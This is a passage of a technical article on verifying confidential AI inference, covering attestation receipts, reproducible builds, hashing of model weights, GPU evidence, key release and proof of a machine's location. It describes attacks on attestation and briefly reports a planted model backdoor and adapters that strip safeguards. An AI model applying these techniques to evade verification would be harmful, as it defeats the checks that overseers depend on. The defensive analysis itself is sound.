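A client who kept the request and the response can also hash them and compare.

The receipt has no field for a job specification, and verifiers must reject any receipt with unknown fields, so a designer can't add one. The verifier has to identify the job from the measurements instead. On TDX, the specification's hash would normally be in RTMR2 or RTMR3, both of which the format treats as optional. Tsyrulnikov therefore requires a verifier who claims that a particular program ran to insist on the registers that identify it. If the hash is in a host-set field, the verifier has to read it from the quote.

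Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that a receipt commits to a request and a response but doesn't show that the model produced the response from the request, so the verifier has to trust the measured code that wrote the receipt. The quote usually dates from when the program started, so a receipt can't rule out later tampering. The format covers TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves but not SEV-SNP or GPUs, where most of the computation takes place.

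Receipts are also a poor way to enforce the limits in a job specification. Each one has a sequence number, but the count restarts when the program does, and compromised software can write any number. In the March 2026 version of the draft, a gap in the numbers meant that receipts were missing. In the July version, a gap only might mean that, and verifiers must not treat the number alone as evidence against replay. An auditor who needs the total amount of work has to get it elsewhere, for example from power or network measurements. An auditor can test the link between request and response by rerunning a random sample of jobs, as Gloria Z suggests.

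### Reproducible builds

All these hashes identify binary files, so an auditor who approves the source code still needs evidence that the measured binary came from it. The best evidence is a reproducible build, which produces the same file, byte for byte, whenever anyone repeats it. To make a build reproducible, the developer fixes the exact version of every compiler, library and build script. The auditor then builds the image independently and compares hashes.

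Meta's service lacked this. Someone compiled the bootloader by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues rated the problem as high severity and described how a developer could have replaced the bootloader with a version that compared only the first 4 bytes of the kernel's hash instead of all 32. The altered bootloader would pass every ordinary test, but an attacker would need only about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts to find a malicious file that it accepted, which is feasible on ordinary computers. The public launch measurement would correctly match the altered bootloader, even though that bootloader had a back door.

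Meta now builds its binaries automatically from recorded source code or checks them against recorded digests, which makes it much harder for one employee to make an unnoticed change. Outsiders still can't reproduce the complete images, so Hess and colleagues consider the issue only partly resolved. A common substitute for reproducing a binary is a trusted builder, such as GitHub's build service, which signs a statement that the binary came from given source code, but the verifier then has to trust the builder as well.

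Customers can't inspect every part of a job specification. Edgeless Systems says that outsiders can reproduce the measurements of the kernel, initial file system and command line for its AI service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but not those of Azure's firmware. A verifier can check that the firmware's hash hasn't changed without knowing what the firmware does. Similarly, Meta publishes digests of its system prompts but keeps the text private. If a job specification includes such a digest, a verifier can confirm that the prompt stayed the same, but not what it told the model to do.

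The list of approved hashes needs protection too. Meta records its hashes in public logs run by the internet company Cloudflare, but WhatsApp's software originally didn't check which log an entry came from. An engineer could have registered a malicious image in an unmonitored test log, and users' phones would have accepted it. Approval also has to expire, because an image keeps its hash after researchers find a flaw in it. WhatsApp's software now accepts only trusted logs and rejects a virtual machine image if its log signature is more than three weeks old.

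## Fixing the model weights and the GPUs that run them

A job specification can name the approved weights, but the guest must still make sure it loads them. A model with 500 billion parameters (the individual learned numbers) fills 1 TB if each parameter takes two bytes. The guest reads a file of this size after launch, from a disk that the host controls. It then copies the weights to GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic. The CPU's quote doesn't describe the GPUs, so the GPUs need separate evidence.

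### One hash or a tree of hashes

The simplest way to bind a large file is to run all of it through a hash function such as SHA-256 and put the result in the quote. This is slow because each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous one, so the work can't be split across processor cores.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, timed this step for three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each took about a minute, and Ministral-8B took 58.4 seconds. If that model's 8 billion parameters take two bytes each, the program hashed 16 GB at about 0.27 GB per second. At the same speed, one core would need about an hour for 1 TB:

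10¹² bytes ÷ (0.27 × 10⁹ bytes per second) ≈ 3,700 seconds

The program was a Python prototype, so a tuned one would probably be faster.

To use many cores, the guest can split the file into pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the list of results. If the work were divided perfectly, 32 cores would finish in about two minutes, but they would need to read 8.6 GB per second, which is more than many disks can supply. The model-signing library described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* can already hash files in pieces, but GPU hashing was still only a possibility when Red Hat wrote about it.

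A hash tree, such as the one dm-verity builds for read-only disks, repeats this grouping until one hash remains. With 4 KiB blocks and 32-byte hashes, a 1 TB file has 244,140,625 blocks and needs a tree of four levels:

| Level of the tree | Hashes it holds | Blocks it needs | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244,140,625 | 1,907,349 | 7.81 GB |
| 2 | 1,907,349 | 14,902 | 61 MB |
| 3 | 14,902 | 117 | 0.48 MB |
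| 4 | 117 | 1 | 4 KiB |

The tree takes up 7.87 GB, about 0.8% of the file. The hash of the single block at level 4 is the root hash, and only those 32 bytes have to go in the quote. The tree can sit on the host's disk without protection, because if anyone changed it, its hashes would no longer lead to the root hash.

A hash tree lets the guest check part of the file without reading the rest. To check one 4 KiB block, the kernel hashes that block and the four tree blocks above it, 20 KiB in total. With a single hash of the whole file, the guest would have to read all 1 TB to check the same block. Building the tree still requires hashing every block once.

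### Checking at load or at every read

A guest that checks the weights at load must hash the same copy it will use. If it hashes the file and later reads the file again to load the model, the host can supply the approved file the first time and a different one the second. Duddu and He avoid this by hashing the copy already in protected memory. For data too large to keep there, they check each part against the hash when the program uses it.

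The guest could instead hash the data as it flows to the GPU. But with a single hash of the whole file, it would detect a bad file only at the end, after its software had already processed unchecked data. That is dangerous with a format such as pickle, which can contain code that runs when the file is loaded.

Modelwrap, a tool from Tinfoil, checks every block as the guest reads it. Tinfoil (2026) describes the process, which begins well before launch:

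1. The tool downloads a fixed version of a model from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, and compares the files with the repository's checksums.
2. It arranges the files in a standard way in a read-only disk image, builds the dm-verity tree and prints the root hash.
3. The operator puts the root hash in the machine's configuration, which the launch measurement covers through the kernel command line.
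4. When the inference server (the program that runs the model and answers requests) reads the weights, any block that fails the dm-verity check causes a read error, and the server never receives the data.

The kernel does the checking, so Tinfoil can use an unmodified inference server such as vLLM, and auditors don't have to examine a custom version.

The root hash is fixed at launch, so Modelwrap suits a machine that serves one model until it shuts down. A machine that changes models needs a runtime register instead.

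The two arrangements also give a verifier slightly different evidence. A Modelwrap guest can produce its quote before it has read any weights, so the quote shows only that this disk can't supply different ones. If a launcher hashes the weights in memory and then extends a runtime register, the quote shows that the launcher read the whole file. In both cases, the verifier has to confirm from the measured code that the inference server uses these weights, and not a second model hidden in its container or downloaded over the network.

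Tinfoil also considered signing the model files and checking the signature after download. It rejected this because a malicious hypervisor could alter the disk after the check. A signature can still show who published the model, and the publisher can sign the root hash.

The image only has to be built once. In Tinfoil's tests, building and writing the image for the 554 GB model Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. At that rate, 1 TB would take about 24 minutes. Loading time matters more in practice because the model is loaded whenever the server starts. From a fast disk with nothing cached, loading took about 80% longer with the checks on. A disk that delivers 5 GB per second without the checks would load 1 TB in 200 seconds, or about 360 seconds with the checks on. Tinfoil expects a newer Linux kernel to improve these reads by roughly 35%.

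Once the weights are loaded into GPU memory, the model answers at full speed because the GPU no longer reads from the disk. But dm-verity no longer protects the weights there.

Anyone can check the root hash of a public model by downloading the same version from Hugging Face and running Tinfoil's open-source *modelwrap* (2026). For a private model, a customer can confirm only that the root hash hasn't changed, and must ask the owner which model it represents. The disk image includes file names and settings as well as weights, so swapping two file names changes the root hash. Meta's digest would have missed that swap.

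### When the hash is right and the model is wrong

The model that answers a request can differ from the file that the guest checked. One common cause is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A loader could read approved 16-bit weights, pass every dm-verity check, and round each weight to one of 16 values before sending it to the GPU. The model would need about a quarter of the memory and might give worse answers, but the quote would still contain the approved hash.

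Tinfoil cites silent quantisation as one reason customers want to verify their models. Quantisation can also affect safety. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks, so ordinary performance tests might miss the change. The job specification should state the numerical precision, and the measured loader should refuse any other. If the operator wants to serve a 4-bit model, it can quantise the file in advance and have the result approved under its own hash.

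An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while leaving the original file untouched. The usual kind, called LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

W′ = W + BA

If a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. An adapter made of two matrices, B with 64 columns and A with 64 rows, contains only 524,288, or about 3% as many. A hash of W doesn't change when someone adds the adapter's product BA, and some inference servers can load adapters while they run.

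Duddu and He trained an adapter, with about 2.1% as many parameters as the model, to keep private text out of the model's answers. All of their adversarial requests to Ministral-8B extracted some private text word for word before they added the adapter, and 18% did afterward. An operator could just as easily use an adapter to remove a protection, so Duddu and He hash the original weights and the adapter together. For the same reason, a job specification should list every permitted adapter or forbid them all.

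Help Net Security reports an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing just 0.02% or so of a model's parameters. A hash of the whole file would reveal this change if the approved hash came from a clean copy. If someone planted the backdoor before approval, the approved hash would match the backdoored model.

A digest can also leave out information that gives the numbers their meaning. Model files store weights in tensors, which are arrays with a name, a shape and a number format. Suppose a digest covers only the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4. If the software reads them by rows, it gets the matrix on the left, and if it reads them by columns, it gets the one on the right:

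```
1 2        1 3
3 4        2 4
```

Multiplying each matrix by the vector (1, 0) gives (1, 3) for the first and (1, 2) for the second. Both matrices have the same digest, but the model computes different results with them. Swapping two tensors of equal size has a similar effect if the digest doesn't cover their names. The digest should therefore cover each tensor's name, shape, format and position.

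The quote should also cover the settings file and the tokenizer, the table that converts text into the tokens a model reads. An operator who changes the tokenizer can change what the model receives without altering the weights. NVIDIA signs its models in the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which puts the hash of every file in one signed list, so a verifier checks the weights, settings and tokenizer together.

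A machine with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so a 1 TB model needs at least two such machines, and each may load only its own part of the model, called a shard. A valid quote from the first machine does not cover the layers on the second, so an operator could show that quote while running altered layers on the second machine.

To prevent this, the model owner can publish a list of all the shards with their hashes and positions. Each guest puts the hash of the full list, its own position and an identifier for the run in its claims document. The verifier then collects a quote from every machine and checks that each position appears exactly once. The guests also have to authenticate one another with keys from their quotes. Otherwise, the operator could collect a full set of good quotes and still route the work through a different machine.

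### Linking the model to an answer

Duddu and He go beyond the loaded file and link the model to each answer. Their system runs a language model inside a confidential virtual machine so that parties who don't trust one another can ask questions about private data. A second model looks for private information in the answers, and rewrites an answer if it finds any. The guest produces three signed statements:

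S(model) = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

S(input) = Sign(Hash(input), nonce)

S(answer) = Sign(Hash(system prompt, S(input), S(model), output), nonce)

S(answer) incorporates the other two statements, so nobody can attach the answer to a different model or question without changing the signed hash. A party can hash its own question and answer to check them. It can't do this for a private system prompt, so the prompt's owner has to publish a hash in advance. The system also signs separate statements for the model that checks answers, because replacing that model could leak private data.

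Duddu and He measured the overhead on an Intel TDX machine with 32 virtual cores and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Hashing the model took 58 to 65 seconds, but the system does this only once, at startup. When parties asked questions about a document, a hardware quote for each statement added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. Having the guest sign with its own key instead, as it does for inference receipts, reduced this to 0.003% to 0.005%.

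A hash tree saves further time when several parties want answers at once. For four parties, the guest hashes each party's question and answer into a leaf and combines the leaves:

root = Hash(Hash(A, B), Hash(C, D))

One hardware quote covers the root of the hash tree. Party C receives C, D and Hash(A, B), which let it recompute the root without revealing the other parties' data. In a test where the parties compared private sets of documents, the attestation time per party fell from about 10 milliseconds with two parties to about 6 milliseconds with six.

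The privacy checks took far longer than the signatures. The model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question about a document, and checking the answer took another 8.6 seconds. If the check found a leak, rewriting the answer took 29.4 seconds. The percentages are relative to the whole system's running time, so they would probably be higher for a chat service without these checks.

An earlier prototype, described in *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), linked the inputs, model and outputs of a small image classifier in an SGX enclave. A hundred classifications took 70 milliseconds, and producing the attestation took 6.6 milliseconds, an increase of more than 9%. Signing takes a few milliseconds whatever the size of the model, so it adds little to the response time of a language model that needs seconds to answer.

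As with inference receipts, the verifier has to trust the measured program to report the weights and the output accurately. The program hashes the weights only at startup, so S(model) stays the same if someone alters them in memory afterwards. Duddu and He exclude side channels, which can leak weights from a TEE, and accept any statement signed with the hardware vendor's key.

### Releasing the decryption key

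On its own, a wrong hash only produces bad evidence, which somebody has to notice. A model owner with secret weights can also encrypt the file and withhold the key until the guest produces an acceptable quote. The operator can then store the encrypted file but can't run the model outside an approved machine.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure:

1. The model owner builds and signs the guest image, encrypts the weights, and gives the key and a release policy to a key service.
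2. The operator launches the image in a confidential virtual machine with the approved GPUs.
3. A verifier sends a fresh nonce, and the guest returns its CPU evidence, GPU evidence and software measurements, all tied to that nonce.
4. The verifier checks the evidence against its reference values and the policy, including the state of the GPUs.
5. The key service checks the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key over a secure channel.
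6. The guest decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The system also has to fail closed, withholding the key if any check is missing or fails. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the key must never reach storage the host can read.

The key service also needs protection, because in NVIDIA's procedure it runs on the customer's premises. If the customer runs it on an ordinary server, an administrator could read the key from that server's memory and decrypt the weights without any attestation. The model owner should therefore host the key service or have it run in its own TEE.

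Encrypted weights still need to be hashed, because ordinary disk encryption hides the contents but doesn't reliably detect changes. A host could corrupt parts of the file without being able to read it. Tinfoil's design both encrypts the disk and checks it with a hash tree.

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, is trying to standardise key release with its Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE published it in September as a preview, with a Python toolkit and a set of tests. The manifest is a file that accompanies the model, identifies its weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it.

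The signatures alone aren't enough, because an attacker could write a permissive manifest and sign it with its own keys. The key service has to fix in advance which manifest it will accept, as Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

The design also deals with relay attacks, in which a dishonest machine passes the nonce to an honest one and returns the honest machine's evidence. The guest on the honest machine creates a temporary key pair and includes the public half in its attestation. The key service then encrypts the model key so that only the private half can decrypt it, so the dishonest machine would be unable to use the encrypted key it receives.

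Permission to use the model also expires, so the guest has to renew it at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop serving and erase the key. This depends on the guest having a clock that the host can't hold back. The guest must also erase the decrypted weights from CPU and GPU memory, because they remain usable after the key is gone. Siddique acknowledges that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the memory is empty.

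There is little public evidence for the design so far. In Siddique's demonstration, the toolkit released a key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, but the attestation was synthetic and the key was a placeholder. The 91 public tests use made-up certificate authorities and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. They show that the decision logic works, and Siddique describes them as a self-test rather than independent certification. Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel machines in two public clouds. Builders would have to repeat this on the hardware they plan to use.

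Two limits would remain even with perfect software. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the key service will still release the key to it, so somebody has to review the code. The key service also can't detect that a valid signature was made with a stolen attestation key. OPAQUE cites published physical attacks of this kind and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

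Key release also doesn't help when a model's weights are public, because the operator can download them without using the key service. An authority that wants to know where such a model runs can rely only on the quote.

### The GPU's own evidence

A confidential virtual machine protects the weights in the CPU's memory, but they have to be copied to the GPU to run the model. If the GPU has no protection, the host may be able to read or change them there. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential computing mode that extends the protected area to the GPU. Intel (2026) stresses that such a GPU isn't a complete TEE on its own, because it relies on the confidential virtual machine to manage it and to control the data it receives.

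NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software, firmware or host system can read the key. On request, the GPU driver returns a signed report and a chain of certificates. The verifier compares the measurements in the report with NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests, which are signed lists of the expected values for each firmware and driver version.

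The guest and the GPU also exchange keys and encrypt everything that passes between them, so the host can carry this traffic but can't read it. For models that need several GPUs, NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation HGX B200 and B300 systems also encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, for up to eight GPUs. The guests have to encrypt network traffic between separate machines themselves.

In NVIDIA's own tests of Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, on a B300 system, confidential mode reduced tokens per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the requests and how many arrived at once. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal speed is near the better end of this range. Attestation normally happens only at startup, so it doesn't slow the model once it is running.

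Intel Trust Authority, an online verification service, collects a TDX quote and the reports of up to eight GPUs in one request. It checks the quote and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's service for checking. It then returns a signed token with one part for the CPU and another for the GPUs, including an overall result and details for each GPU. If NVIDIA's service is down, the customer gets no token. A customer can install a local verifier to reduce this risk, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate information.

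Intel's sample token contains each GPU's identifier, firmware version, driver version, nonce and debugging status, but no field describes the model. The evidence that the GPUs run the approved weights is therefore indirect. It consists of the guest's measured code having checked the weights and sent them over an encrypted link to a GPU with approved firmware.

The token also covers only the GPUs that the guest reported. It can't show that the operator has no others in the building, so an auditor who wants to know the total computing power at a site also needs an inventory.

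### Borrowed GPU evidence

Valid CPU evidence and valid GPU evidence can come from equipment that has never been used together. Suppose an operator who wants to copy the weights uses an unprotected GPU and runs a guest with altered software. The guest forwards the verifier's nonce to a protected GPU in another rack, which signs a report containing the nonce. The guest then sends that report with its own quote, and both signatures are valid and recent.

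A combined token doesn't rule this out. According to Intel, the client software collects the CPU and GPU evidence separately, and the GPU may be in a remote server. Intel's signature on the token shows that the two verifiers accepted the evidence, but the guest might still send its work to a different GPU. The verifier would catch the operator in this example only by finding the altered software in the guest's measurements.

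The tie between the GPU and the virtual machine therefore has to come from measured code in the guest, which can make it as follows:

1. The guest opens an encrypted channel to each GPU and checks that the GPU at the other end holds the key named in its certificate.
2. It requests a report from that GPU, using a hash of the verifier's nonce and the guest's own public key as the GPU's nonce.
3. It checks the report, or asks a verifier to do so, and refuses to use the GPU if the check fails.
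4. It writes the GPU's identifier and the hash of its report in the claims document, whose hash goes in report data.
5. It sends the weights and all requests only through the channels that it has checked.

The special nonce prevents an operator from reusing a report that the GPU made for another guest. The CPU's signature covers the GPU report through its entry in the claims document, so nobody can swap the report later. But a dishonest guest could get a distant GPU to sign the same special nonce and then write that GPU's identifier in its own claims document. Only code that opens the channel properly and sends the work through it can prevent this, so the verifier must require measurements that identify such code.

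Even if the guest is honest, the host carries the encrypted traffic between the guest and its GPU, so it could relay that traffic to a genuine GPU in another building without the guest detecting it. The data would stay secret, and the approved job would still run on the GPU named in the quote, but checking the CPU's location wouldn't reveal where most of the computation took place.

Standards work doesn't yet close this gap. IETF's *Composite Platform Attestation* (2026), an Internet-Draft from September, proposes a format that binds evidence from a platform's components into one signed token and uses the components' identities to detect substitutions. The draft explicitly excludes guarantees about which physical slot a component occupies and about relays on the connection between components. It also excludes attestation by the tenant's virtual machine, the kind a cloud customer needs.

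A verifier who cares about location should therefore compare the GPU identifiers in the claims document with a list of the GPUs installed at the site, which somebody has to compile by inspecting the site. The comparison also assumes that the CPU's quote is genuine. Researchers have demonstrated that an operator who extracts a CPU attestation key through a physical attack can forge a quote for the honest guest code and attach a real GPU's report to it.

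## Tying the machine to a known site

An ordinary quote shows which program ran on a genuine processor but not where that processor is, even though the quote's value depends partly on location. Rezabek and colleagues note that Intel and AMD don't promise to stop attackers who tamper with the hardware, because they assume that the machine is in a guarded data centre. A verifier can't check that assumption from the quote.

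*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how easily someone could exploit this on Google's cloud before Google added a check for it. Google publishes the virtual firmware for its TDX machines, so anyone with a TDX server could download and boot it in a basement. The resulting quote would carry a valid signature and the firmware measurement that a verifier expects from Google.

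One solution is to have someone who knows where the machine is vouch for its location. *Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, uses the term "Proof of Cloud" for cryptographic evidence that a confidential workload runs on hardware in a known provider's environment. This evidence relies on the provider's or an inspector's records, whereas methods based on signal delay or satellites try to measure the machine's position.

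### Google's registry of TDX hosts

Google's check uses two values that a verifier already receives. The first is the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a platform identifier in the certificate that accompanies a TDX quote. The second is MROWNER, one of the fields that the host sets before launch. The check has four steps:

1. The verifier checks the quote's signature and nonce as usual.
2. It reads the PPID, a string of 32 hexadecimal characters, from the certificate.
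3. It looks up the PPID in Google's public confidential host registry and downloads the machine's record.
4. It writes the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's instance number as a canonical text, hashes the text with SHA-384, and compares the result with MROWNER.

Google's sample record contains only two facts:

```
{
  "zone": "us-central1",
  "timestamp": "2026-02-17T11:25:12Z"
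}
```

The first entry is Google's name for its region in Iowa, so the record locates the machine to a region but not to a building. The timestamp shows when Google last provisioned the machine's attestation certificates. The text behind MROWNER names a smaller zone, such as us-central1-c, and a verifier can check that this zone lies in the recorded region.

Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in TEEs, has added the lookup to its verification software. The lookup takes one web request but works only for Google's machines.

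Neither half of the check is enough alone. MROWNER is the weaker half, because another operator can write the same value:

MROWNER = SHA-384({"instanceId":…,"numericalProjectId":…,"zone":…})

None of the three inputs is a secret key, so an operator in another city who learns them can compute the hash, put it in MROWNER and launch a virtual machine on its own TDX server. The hardware will sign the hash like any other host-set value. Google writes that the match ties a quote to one customer's instance, but this is true only if the PPID has shown that the machine is Google's and Google's own software wrote the field.

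The PPID alone shows that Google has registered the machine, but not whose virtual machine produced the quote. A competitor could rent a virtual machine on a registered host, boot the same public image and present the resulting quote as the customer's, and the lookup would still succeed. Checking MROWNER would reveal the substitution, because Google's host software would have written the competitor's project number in that field.

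Even the two halves together may fail on bare-metal servers, where a tenant rents the whole machine and runs its own host software. Google offers such servers with TDX. A tenant who controls the host can set MROWNER to another customer's value. If the registry includes these servers, both halves would pass, and the verifier could not tell from the sample record what kind of server it was.

More generally, the lookup can't detect that a registered machine has moved, because the PPID identifies the machine and not the building. A stolen server would still pass as a machine in Iowa until Google removed its record. The thief would also control the host and could write any value in MROWNER. A verifier can reject records with old timestamps, but a recent timestamp shows only that Google recently provisioned certificates, and the server may have left the building since then.

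The sample record is also unsigned. The verifier can trust it on arrival because it comes over a secure connection from Google, but a saved copy wouldn't convince anyone else, since anybody could have typed those two lines. An auditor who may have to defend a finding years later needs a signed statement.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July 2026 Internet-Draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, defines its format. The owner (a cloud provider or fleet manager) signs the POE, not Intel. The verifier has to decide in advance whose signatures to accept.

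The statement identifies the machine by its Platform Instance Identity (PIID), a value of 16 or 32 bytes that also appears in the attestation evidence. If the two values match, the verifier reports the owner's name, preferably an internet domain name such as csp.example. It should also report who signed the statement, because the signer and the owner can be different organisations.

A PIID is easier to retire than a PPID. The machine generates its PIID at first boot, and the operator can replace it with a factory reset. Resetting a server before selling it therefore makes every earlier endorsement of that server useless. The provider must still be able to recognise its own servers after a reset, and Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a longer article with the same title as the paper, explains how. Each processor has a permanent registration number, which the provider records when it acquires the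 processor. Intel then signs a manifest that links the current PIID to the processors in the machine, so the provider can check them against its inventory before signing a new endorsement.

If nobody resets the server, the endorsement remains valid until it expires. The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. The signer can revoke a signing certificate, but this cancels every endorsement made under it, so Bronk and colleagues suggest a separate certificate for each fleet, tenant or batch. They also recommend short lifetimes, although Intel's own tool defaults to five years. Their sample endorsement runs from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031. A server with that endorsement, stolen in June 2028 and never reset, could pass as the provider's for three more years.

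The main weakness of an endorsement as evidence of location is that its format holds only one fact about the machine, the owner's name. The name csp.example would fit a server in Frankfurt or one in Singapore. A provider could sign endorsements for a name such as frankfurt.csp.example, because the draft leaves the meaning of the name to the verifier's policy. The provider and its customers would have to agree on what the name meant, and the provider would have to reset and re-endorse the server whenever it moved.

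An endorsement has three advantages over Google's registry: any hosting company can issue one, it can travel with the quote, and an auditor can still verify its signature later. For now, only Google's check is in use. The Ritual engineer found that Intel hadn't yet released tools for POE and that nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD SEV-SNP. Intel has since released the first version of a generator, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's community forum. That version extracts the identifiers a provider needs for its endorsements.

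### The Proof of Cloud Alliance

Some hosting companies can't or won't vouch for their machines, so the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of mostly blockchain and confidential computing companies, maintains its own database of machines. One member, zkVerify (2025), describes the database as a public registry that links hardware identifiers from Intel and AMD machines to the facilities that house them. Members can add entries but can't delete them. Several members check and sign each entry, so one dishonest or careless member can't add a false entry alone.

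The members held their first attestation ceremony at Devconnect, a conference for Ethereum developers. They sent random challenges to five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, checked the TDX quotes as they arrived, and compared hashes of the results. This shows that five genuine machines were running and responding, but not where they were, because a machine in a basement could have returned the same responses over the internet. zkVerify lists facility visits among the alliance's methods but doesn't mention one in its account of the ceremony.

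Even during a site visit, the quote an inspector reads on a server's screen may have come from a different server. To rule this out, the inspector could disconnect the inspected server from the network, boot it from a trusted disk and read its identifier directly.

The Ritual engineer reports that the alliance plans three levels of assurance and that only the first, human witnesses, was operating. The second would add evidence from a TPM, and the third would add continuous monitoring. At the time, outsiders couldn't query the registry. Phala, another member, advertises that customers can detect and revoke relocated hardware immediately. Witnesses don't seem able to support that claim, because nobody would detect a move between visits. Some members, including Phala, also run their services on rented servers like these and have a commercial interest in getting them approved.

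### Linking the quote to the provider's TPM

Registries and endorsements identify a machine but don't show what host software it runs. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) covers both the machine and its software. *TEE engineering Part 1* introduced the term for the main benefit of Microsoft's attestation service, the provider's signed confirmation that an enclave runs in its cloud. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Rezabek and colleagues propose a way to get this assurance from a TPM, without relying on a provider's online service to evaluate the evidence.

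Every TPM has a permanent identity key with a certificate. DCEA requires the cloud provider to issue this certificate, which serves as the provider's statement that the TPM is in its data centre. Certificates for virtual TPMs often include the cloud region and zone, which can supply the location claim. The remaining problem is to show that the TPM and the confidential virtual machine are on the same server.

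In the managed scenario, the provider runs both the host software and a virtual TPM. The guest requests a TDX quote and a TPM quote with the same nonce. Both quotes record the guest's boot, the TDX quote in its launch measurement and runtime registers and the TPM quote in the TPM's registers. The two records divide the boot differently, so software in the guest may have to replay the TPM's event log before it can compare them. If they disagree, the quotes don't describe the same boot.

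The guest can make this comparison and release only a yes or no, which keeps the region private. If a verifier needs the region, the guest can copy it from the certificate into the claims document. Here the provider runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificate, so the verifier has to trust the provider to do both correctly.

The bare-metal scenario assumes that the host software may be hostile. A tenant rents the whole server and installs the hypervisor, while the provider guards the building and certifies the server's physical TPM. DCEA then works as follows:

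1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM program and a small attestation agent into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half, which links the key to the provider's certificate.
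3. The guest puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier checks both quotes, both certificate chains, the nonces, the key's hash and the measurements of the host software.

The formal version of the protocol combines the key and the nonce in one hash:

report data = SHA-384(K ‖ n)

K is the virtual TPM's public key and n is the verifier's nonce. Both can also go in the claims document. Rezabek and colleagues allow the key's hash to go in MRCONFIGID too, but the host sets that field, so the guest would then need to check the value against the key it uses.

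### The mix-and-match attack

DCEA is designed mainly to stop an operator from combining genuine evidence from two machines. Suppose an operator runs the confidential virtual machine on a server in its basement and also rents an honest server in a cloud data centre. When a verifier asks for evidence, the basement server produces the TDX quote and the cloud server produces the TPM quote. The operator forwards the same nonce to both servers and installs the same software on them, so the nonces and boot records match. A verifier who checked only these would wrongly conclude that the virtual machine was in the data centre.

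DCEA blocks several versions of this attack:

| What the operator tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Using a TPM of its own in the basement | The provider hasn't certified that TPM |
| Copying the cloud server's TPM key to the basement | The key works only on the cloud server's own TPM |
| Altering the cloud server's host software so that it signs anything | Registers 17 and 18 change, and the key stops working |
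| Sending a TPM quote signed with a different key | The key's hash in the TDX quote doesn't match |
| Running different boot software in the basement | The two boot records disagree |

Rezabek and colleagues support the design with a formal proof in the universal composability framework. This method defines an ideal system that is secure by construction, then shows that no observer can distinguish the real protocol from it. The ideal system in this proof is a TEE with an extra command that proves its location in the cloud. "Location" means the same physical platform as a certified TPM, not a set of coordinates.

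The proof assumes that:

- Intel's keys and the TPM's certificate are genuine, and nobody has compromised the supply chain.
- Nobody tampers physically with the processor, the TPM or the server.
- The hardware has no undiscovered flaws that an attacker could use.
- The attacker controls the host software and the network, and nothing more.

The argument also uses an existing framework for modelling TEEs. One step relies on a conjecture in that framework, so the result is less settled than the word "proof" suggests.

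The argument also doesn't clearly cover a practical case in which the operator leaves the cloud server's approved software unchanged and forwards every TPM request from the basement guest to that server. The guest receives the TPM's public key through the host, so it would hash the cloud TPM's key, and the two hashes would match. The boot records could match as well, because Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that two machines with identical software produce identical records. They argue in their proof that a distant machine would either lack the signing key or fail to unlock it, but the cloud server has the key and its approved software unlocks it.

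This relay fails if the approved host software serves the virtual TPM only to guests on the same server, because the cloud server will then reject the forwarded requests. A verifier should confirm this restriction in the source code before accepting the software's measurements. The provider could also publish which PPID belongs with which TPM certificate, so that a verifier could see that the basement server's quote contains the wrong PPID.

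Flashbots suggests time limits on the answers as a further defence, but a TPM is poorly suited to this. A relay over 1,000 km of optical fibre adds only about 10 milliseconds to the round trip. In tests by Rezabek and colleagues, a physical TPM took about 550 milliseconds to produce a quote, and the time varied noticeably between runs.

### Speed and availability

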